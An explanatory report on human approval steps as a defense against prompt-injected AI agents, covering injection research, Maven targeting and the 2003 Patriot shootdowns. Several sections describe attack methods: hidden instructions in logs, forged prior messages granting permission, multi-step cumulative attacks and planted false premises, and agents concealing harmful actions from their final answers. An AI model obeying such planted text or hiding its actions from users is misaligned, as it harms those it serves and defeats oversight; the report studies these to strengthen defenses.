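# Human confirmation as a defense against hijacked AI agents in military operations

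## What a confirmation step is meant to stop

Human confirmation is a safeguard that prevents an AI agent from carrying out an action, such as sending a file or cutting a machine off from a network, until a person approves it. Developers of commercial agents rely on this step, and armed forces have long applied the same idea to weapons. The hardest case is when an enemy has planted text in the material the agent reads. The agent then proposes an action that serves the enemy, and an officer with many other requests to clear has to recognize that it does.

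No published test appears to have put military operators in exactly that position. The evidence is indirect and comes from military systems in which operators approve or veto machine recommendations, experiments on people who supervise AI agents, and older approval steps in payments, logins, cyber defense and hospitals.

### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

A large language model on its own only produces text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "agent" for a system that connects such a model to ordinary software so that it can run external tools. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as the name of a tool that isolates machines and the name of the server to isolate. The software executes the request and returns the result to the model as text.

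An agent is vulnerable through the text its tools return. The model receives this text in the same stream as its user's orders, and nothing reliably marks which is which. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an openly downloadable model, describes a simple case in which a planted message redirects an agent into forwarding its user's data to an attacker. An injected action is any action that an agent proposes or takes because of such instructions or because of false data planted for it to find.

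In cyber defense, an attacker can easily get text in front of the agent. Security logs record what intruders did, and intruders choose much of the wording, such as the web address they request or the user name they try at a login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the same request that trips an alarm can carry an instruction to dismiss it. Their experiments used one small, older model without tools, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but attackers can put text in the logs whichever model reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on IT-operations agents that had real tools, in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and steered the agents into compromising their own computer clusters.

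### Why injection remains unsolved

The most useful public count of successful attacks comes from a red-teaming competition, in which outsiders are invited to attack systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it triggered the harmful action and left no clue of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

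Even a 0.5% success rate matters if an enemy can try many times. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. They aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, and contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. Still, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues found one family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants could read the whole conversation before the injection point and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the organizers treat their rates as an upper bound for a single turn. An enemy outside a headquarters would usually know far less.

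Newer figures vary too much by attack and model for one number to describe the present state. Reflection AI tested eleven models with one fixed message that posed as the user, and found success rates from 0% to about 45%. A short standing instruction to ignore commands in tool output lowered the highest rate to 11.6%. The instruction is easy to add and worth having, but the test measured resistance to only one unchanging message. When the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Reflection's own model, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find an attack that worked in most scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that spans several model families, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when an AI judge scores the attack runs and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

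Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better filters address a shrinking share of the problem, because an attack can work by changing what the agent believes about its situation, without anything that resembles a command. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. Two injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. It is fair to object that the makers trained these classifiers to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions", which the emails did not contain, but a real attack can leave out those phrases too.

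In their second experiment, an attacking model could revise the emails it sent to an AI assistant that had no authorization from its user to send anything. The attacker could read the assistant's operating instructions and had three runs of up to 15 tries in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message in the thread, in which the user appeared to grant permission.

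If two situations look identical to an agent, but the permission is real in one and forged by an attacker in the other, the agent must act with the same probability in both, whatever its policy. Raising that probability lets more attacks through, and lowering it blocks more legitimate work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They list consulting the user among the ways to tell the two situations apart, which is the purpose of a confirmation step.

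### Forms of human approval

The most common form of human confirmation in products is the confirmation gate, which blocks an action until a person approves it. That person is the reviewer, and the screen or message on which they decide is the approval prompt. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that four used approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permission settings covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Claude and Codex prompted by default but also appeared to let an AI reviewer approve some actions. The researchers found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They reported that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control.

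Besides confirmation, there are two related safeguards. OpenAI has used a "watch mode" for browser agents, in which the agent works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user keeps the page in view. Developers also train models to refuse some tasks, such as certain financial transactions. Refusal needs no reviewer, but it depends on the model's judgment, which a prompt injection can corrupt.

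Military writing draws a similar distinction. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act without that person's decision, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, a supervised action goes ahead, but one that requires confirmation does not.

Human vetting is already standard guidance for some defensive actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that limits automated containment (automatically cutting off suspect machines) in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted.

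### One server, three kinds of injected action

Suppose a headquarters runs a cyber-defense agent that reads network logs and can isolate machines with a duty officer's approval. The enemy has planted malicious text in one of those logs. The agent then asks to isolate a server that carries air-defense data, falsely reporting that the server is compromised. Whether the officer has any chance of refusing depends on how the enemy built the attack.

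In the simplest version of the attack, a hidden instruction in the log tells the agent to isolate the server, and the agent's confirmation request names that server. The server is on a list of machines that nobody may disconnect without the air-defense commander's consent. This is a local violation, meaning that the fault is visible in the request itself. To catch it, the officer must see the machine's true name on the screen and know the list.

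A cleverer enemy splits the attack into steps. The injected instruction first leads the agent to move the air-defense feed onto an ordinary file server, supposedly for load balancing. An hour later, the agent asks to isolate that server, which is on no list and which it has permission to isolate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, a request that looks permitted and is harmful only in light of earlier steps. The paper gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. To know to refuse, the auditor's client would need to see where the report's contents came from, next to the original restriction.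 The duty officer likewise needs to see the earlier move, the standing order it endangers, and how the two are connected. A list of two hundred log events may technically contain this information, but it doesn't make the connection clear.

The enemy can also mislead the agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose forged log entries show the air-defense server contacting a known hostile address. The agent concludes, as any competent analyst would, that the server is infected, and proposes the standard response of isolating it. The forged entries are a planted premise, a false fact that an adversary puts in the agent's sources to make a harmful action look correct. The officer may know what the server carries and approve for that very reason, since a real infection there would be an emergency. More history from the same log would only make the infection look more real. Evidence from a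 channel the enemy cannot write to would help, such as a call to the server's crew or a sensor on a separate network.

Consulting a person helps less against a forged fact about a distant machine than against forged permission from the user. The user knows at once that she never gave permission, but an officer asked to confirm an action starts out with no better information about the machine than the agent has.

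### Six conditions for a working gate

Two rates describe how well a gate performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests the reviewer refuses. Both matter because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every attack but also halts the headquarters' work. A gate can do well on both only if six conditions all hold.

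1. The action reaches the gate. Designers usually exempt routine steps to keep the number of prompts down, and an attacker can work inside the exemption, as with the move of the air-defense feed. Some harm involves no action at all. Pandey and Bhujang note that a corrupted incident summary can delay containment or mislead an analyst, and nobody is asked to approve a summary's omissions.

2. The screen shows what will run. An agent under injection may describe its action falsely, and in most of the competition's scenarios a winning attack had to keep the agent's final answer clean. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the prompt to show the actual tool, file and recipient as a separate monitor recorded them, rather than the agent's paraphrase. The strictest version is a trusted display, a screen that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter.

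3. The reviewer can tell right from wrong. For a local violation a truthful screen and knowledge of the rules may be enough. A cumulative violation calls for connected history, and a planted premise for outside evidence, which no redesign of the prompt can supply if the only source is the poisoned log.

4. The reviewer has time and attention. Operational tempo, the rate at which decisions must be made for an operation to keep its pace, sets the seconds available for each request, in cyber defense as in the approval of AI-recommended targets. Two habits then eat into the attention that remains. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Habituation is the fading of attention to a prompt that keeps recurring and is nearly always harmless. A mostly reliable agent encourages both, and experiments with coding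 agents have begun to measure the effect on catch rates.

5. Refusal is possible in practice. The officer needs the authority to say no and something else to do about the suspected intrusion, such as restricting the server's outside connections while someone checks. An officer who must answer for every infection left running, but not for a mistaken isolation, will approve. Software that repeats a refused request until someone accepts it has the same effect.

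6. What runs is what the reviewer approved. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, warn that for agents that work by clicking on a live screen, even a short delay can open a gap between the check and the execution. In the headquarters, the officer might approve the isolation of a harmless machine by name while an altered inventory entry points that name at the air-defense server. The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact machine and to ask again if anything changes before execution.

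## Approving AI-recommended targets in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and organizing strikes on them. Its users already accept or reject a machine's recommendations at high speed, so their work closely resembles the duty officer's task. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January.

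Nobody appears to have published a test of how often Maven users catch a bad recommendation. The public evidence consists of descriptions of the workflow, figures on its speed, and a few accounts from people who have worked with such systems.

### From a sensor feed to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how drone footage can lead to a strike. If a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a farm building, Maven puts the video on a single map with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, which recognizes objects in images, marks the launcher with a yellow box on an analyst's screen.

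The analyst makes the first decision, which is whether to accept the label or correct it. Accepting it means only that the analyst agrees that the box contains a launcher, and doesn't commit anyone to firing at the launcher.

Other staff then turn the detection into a target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the sequence that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practiced in Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series it used to refine Maven. Soldiers confirm the object's identity and location, rule out anything they may not lawfully strike, set priorities and assign each target to a unit that can fire. Maven helps with the assignment by ranking the available aircraft and other weapons on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

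The request then goes up the chain of command, whose approval is the confirmation gate for the strike. After the strike, analysts use sensor feeds to judge the damage. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so it is unclear how much of the original footage commanders normally look at before approving a strike, or whether they work mainly from a summary.

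Maven also uses large language models, which makes prompt injection possible. Users can question the system in ordinary language. A former chief technology officer of the program told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, for her book on Project Maven, that the models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. CSIS also describes a tool for analyzing documents that users upload, and a Palantir demonstration in which an agent took in drone detections and recommended next steps. A language model that reads a captured document or an intercepted message might follow instructions written in it. A computer-vision model doesn't follow written instructions, although a decoy can fool it.

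Until now that language model has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Replacing Claude could change how well Maven resists injection. In the red-teaming competition of Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded about seventeen times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. However, the competition tested commercial models from late 2025, and Maven's configuration isn't public.

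### Agent Network

Agent Network, a Pentagon project to use AI agents in battle management and targeting, would give software more of this work. It is one of seven priority projects in the AI strategy that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The project's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the process from detecting a target to destroying it.

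The Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network in June, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

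An option is harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the image under it. A commander who receives an option depends on the agent's account of what it found in systems too large for anyone to search in the time available. If planted text has shaped that account, the approval prompt shows the commander the enemy's version of events. The agent also decides which options to show, and no approval step covers the ones it leaves out, so an adversary may have influenced the list even if the commander makes every decision.

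In the January strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He ordered monthly reports on how fast each priority project deploys its tools and how much time they save in operations. He also asked for measures of usage and mission impact, but not for the share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which makes that omission worse because reviewers learn from experience which of a model's mistakes to look for, and the model may change before they have learned much.

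### What the tempo figures count

Reports on Maven often mention together several large numbers that count different things. The largest are counts of targets processed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's figures as around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. These figures measure how many targets the system can handle, not how many a person examined or approved, or how many led to a strike. An anonymous intelligence official quoted in Manson's book credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. That is consistent with her figures but adds little support for them, because both come through Manson.

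The number of targets struck is smaller. Central Command has published running totals for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. It claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station. The total was close to 2,000 after roughly 100 hours, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, and above 5,000 after ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The Jerusalem Post reported the announcement of the 10,000th target in the fourth week. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, according to Harper.

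That total averages about 340 targets a day, and fewer than 290 a day after the first ten days. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day three weeks into the campaign. The official totals are closer to the bottom of that range.

None of these counts shows how many targets anyone approved on a particular day. Staff can prepare and approve a target long before a war begins, so 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours need not mean 1,000 approvals in that time. The totals also don't separate targets that Maven recommended from targets that analysts found in other ways. CSIS says only that the United States used Maven "to help" strike the first thousand.

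Decisions are the most relevant unit for a confirmation gate, and the best-known figure for them is a goal that Army leaders described to Probasco's team. They wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If 20 people shared that load equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco also found that, in exercises, a Maven targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The comparison doesn't include error rates, however, and nothing in the published account indicates that anyone fed the exercise cell false intelligence.

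Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is about 70 an hour around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the article doesn't give the number of analysts, which is needed to estimate the time per target.

A high tempo can still leave time for careful review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. On those numbers, a 100-minute task included 3 minutes of analysis. If software did nearly all the gathering, analysts could spend 9 minutes on analysis and finish the task in 10. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but the argument is sound as long as commanders use some of the saved time for scrutiny. With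 5,000 targets a day in the system and a stated aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, they seem more likely to use it to process more targets.

### Accounts of approval at speed

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and came to trust the system. As potential targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. The account in GZERO Media doesn't give the number he accepted or the number that were wrong. If nearly all the recommendations were right, accepting them quickly may have been sensible. He also seems to have been working at an early stage, where potential targets enter the process and other people still have to approve any strike. But he would have accepted a false target that looked like the rest, and each later reviewer would then have seen that a trained soldier had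 already accepted it.

The best-known allegations of rapid approval concern Israel. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence allegedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. One of his six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

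No outside body has been able to audit either account. If the officers' account is right, the reviews were too short and also checked too little. About ten in a batch of 100 people would have been wrongly marked, and checking whether the target was male could expose only the women among them. A man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone would pass that check however long it took. No enemy planted these errors, but an adversary who knew what the reviewers checked could plant errors that would pass.

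### Final authority and real control

The Pentagon says commanders make the final decision. During the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He also said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

The main written policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023, which one official, quoted by DoD ManTech, called "a clarification, not a major change." Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or specify what evidence the operator must see. Whether the directive applies to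 software like Maven is also open to dispute. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon system needs updating to include software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on June 5, 2026, orders the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition without requiring human approval before it acts.

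Bloomberg reporters saw an unpublished April revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which they describe in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. In a chapter on the future, the drafters also expect a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the chapter doesn't contradict that as a description of current practice. But if humans only monitored the system, an injected action would no longer have to wait for their approval.

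There is a serious case for monitoring in some settings. Ukraine's Octopus drone intercepts incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor fire under preset rules. It would reserve case-by-case approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. Many planned strikes on buildings fit that description, because a building can't move while someone reviews the strike.

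Witnesses questioned the value of formal approval at a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She argued that the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can change its output substantially, and that staff may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. This would hamper any investigation of a suspected injection.

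The Pentagon and the witnesses can both be right, because the Pentagon is describing who has authority and the witnesses are describing what that person can detect. The military could narrow the gap by publishing how many recommendations its reviewers reject, how long they take, and how many planted errors they find in exercises. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked the commission to what extent the Pentagon is even collecting data to verify the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. The June memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security, which could host such tests.

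The Pentagon's internal safeguards look uneven. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its ten positions. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence about Maven in particular.

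Training also matters because Maven's user base has grown quickly. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for an eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but operators probably need longer to learn to recognize false recommendations that look plausible. The Patriot missile system provides some evidence on how trained crews have handled that problem.

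### A planted premise in a target recommendation

No public source appears to document an injected action in Maven, Agent Network or a comparable targeting system. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the systems run on classified networks, a successful attack might look like an ordinary intelligence error, and neither the attacker nor the victim would have much reason to announce it.

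A reviewer could catch some attacks. If injected text led an agent to propose a strike on a hospital that is on a no-strike list, that would be a local violation, which an officer or a simple automated check could catch by comparing the location with the list. A planted premise is harder to catch. Suppose an enemy wants to draw fire onto an unimportant building, or to provoke a strike that kills civilians and damages US standing. The enemy lets US intelligence obtain false messages and documents suggesting that the building is a command post. An agent reads them, connects them with real vehicle movements nearby and recommends the building as a target, with a suitable aircraft and a short summary of the evidence.

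The commander's screen would then show a real building, coordinates that match the image and an available aircraft. Only the claim about what happens inside the building would be false, and she couldn't check it from an image of the roof. As with the forged server logs, she would need evidence that reached her through a channel the enemy could not influence.

Militaries have always faced this kind of deception when gathering intelligence, and analysts have methods for judging a source. An agent makes the problem worse when it merges many reports into one confidently worded paragraph. If five documents all derive from one planted message, the commander may mistake one source for five. The hope in the April doctrine is that AI will corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. This would work against an enemy who can deceive only one platform, provided the software tracks which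 reports are independent.

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war shows how much can depend on a building's use. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. US investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the public doesn't know whether outdated data or Maven played any part. Nothing suggests that an enemy planted false data.

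Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would be easy to add and valuable for catching an honest mistake, such as one about a school that has a website. It would be less dependable against an enemy, who can also edit public pages. A false public entry that marks a command post as a clinic might protect it from attack, and a map that shows only an unnamed building would not expose a planted claim about its use.

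An enemy could also try to get a real target dismissed. The Army's 1,000 decisions an hour include decisions not to strike, and forged evidence that a launcher is a decoy could lead an agent to rank it low or leave it out. The commander would then never be asked to approve a strike on it. To catch this, someone would have to review a sample of the targets the agent discarded, which takes time from the people already reviewing the ones it proposed.

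## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the operator's veto

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and can fire interceptors at those that meet its criteria for a threat. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must confirm each shot before the system fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Trained crews could have prevented both shots, and investigators later explained in unusual detail why the crews didn't.

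### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in London), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British Board of Inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming directly toward them.

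The battery sent the track an electronic query through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The battery received no reply, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired.

US Central Command's investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew also had good reason not to hesitate, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

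The crew had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery, and they couldn't see the wider air traffic. The British board thought that if they had seen it, they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the system would then have reclassified it.

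The published accounts don't clearly state which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, so the semi-automatic case was more likely the Tornado. If so, the system required human confirmation, and the reviewer approved a false identification.

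### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

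On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once.

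When the interceptor's onboard seeker found no ballistic missile, the interceptor homed in on an F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lt. Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. He doesn't say how long the director had to decide.

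The standby rule did stop the system from firing until a person intervened. It failed because the order that lifted it had an effect in the software that the director did not intend. A confirmation gate for an AI agent could fail in the same way if its designers built it from an existing control. For example, a duty officer might click "prepare isolation" to save time while she checks a report, unaware that a standing rule executes every prepared isolation.

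### Four causes

The errors began with misclassification. Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types of such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The British board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. In the F/A-18 case, the track itself was false. During an engagement, operators can only notice that something looks wrong, because they can't repair faults like these.

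Without identification signals, the Patriot crew lacked one of the best clues to the Tornado's identity. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had found it working before takeoff, but the board saw no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board held that this made the accident more likely, though the codes would not have helped if the transponder had lost all power.

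The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, had also performed poorly in many training exercises. When friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a missing reply is weak evidence that a track is hostile, but the crew's procedures gave it more weight.

In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system's classifications. They practiced recognizing generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training. He had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. Years later, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

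The Army had also borrowed Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to confuse with the target. In Iraq, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

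Still, the crews had some reason to trust Patriot. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. Hawley counts two friendly-fire cases among 11 engagements, so the target was real in the other nine. These figures don't show how often crews caught false tracks, because the published accounts don't include the number they declined to engage.

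The fourth cause was a lack of time. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A minute may be enough to ask someone with more information whether a friendly aircraft is in the area, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a good way to ask, as well as time to think.

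### Aegis and the Navy's choice

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles. The two systems have almost the same automated functions. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for an operator to engage, or fire by themselves unless the operator stops them. But the Army and Navy gave their operators different roles. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

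According to a 1991 Navy training manual, IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, so sailors were to send as many air units as possible to a contact that did not answer. This is an independent check, since a pilot who looks at an aircraft doesn't depend on its transponder. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy, which was also the Army's default.

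The Navy's approach did not prevent the worst accident involving either system. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew trusted the machine too little, and a duty officer who has learned to distrust an agent could make a similar mistake by dismissing a true report of an infection.

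The comparison with the Navy shows that automatic firing by default was an organizational choice, since the Navy chose otherwise with very similar technology. It doesn't show which approach makes fewer errors, because there are too few accidents, the study gives no error rates, and a large warship has more people to examine a track than a battery in the desert does.

### Aircraft-identification experiments

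Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as approving an injected action, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an intrusion that a hijacked agent left out of its report.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a new system could leave them at the stage where they are most likely to over-rely on it. This is a concern for Maven, whose user base is growing fast.

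For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Participants used the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The main analysis covered only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

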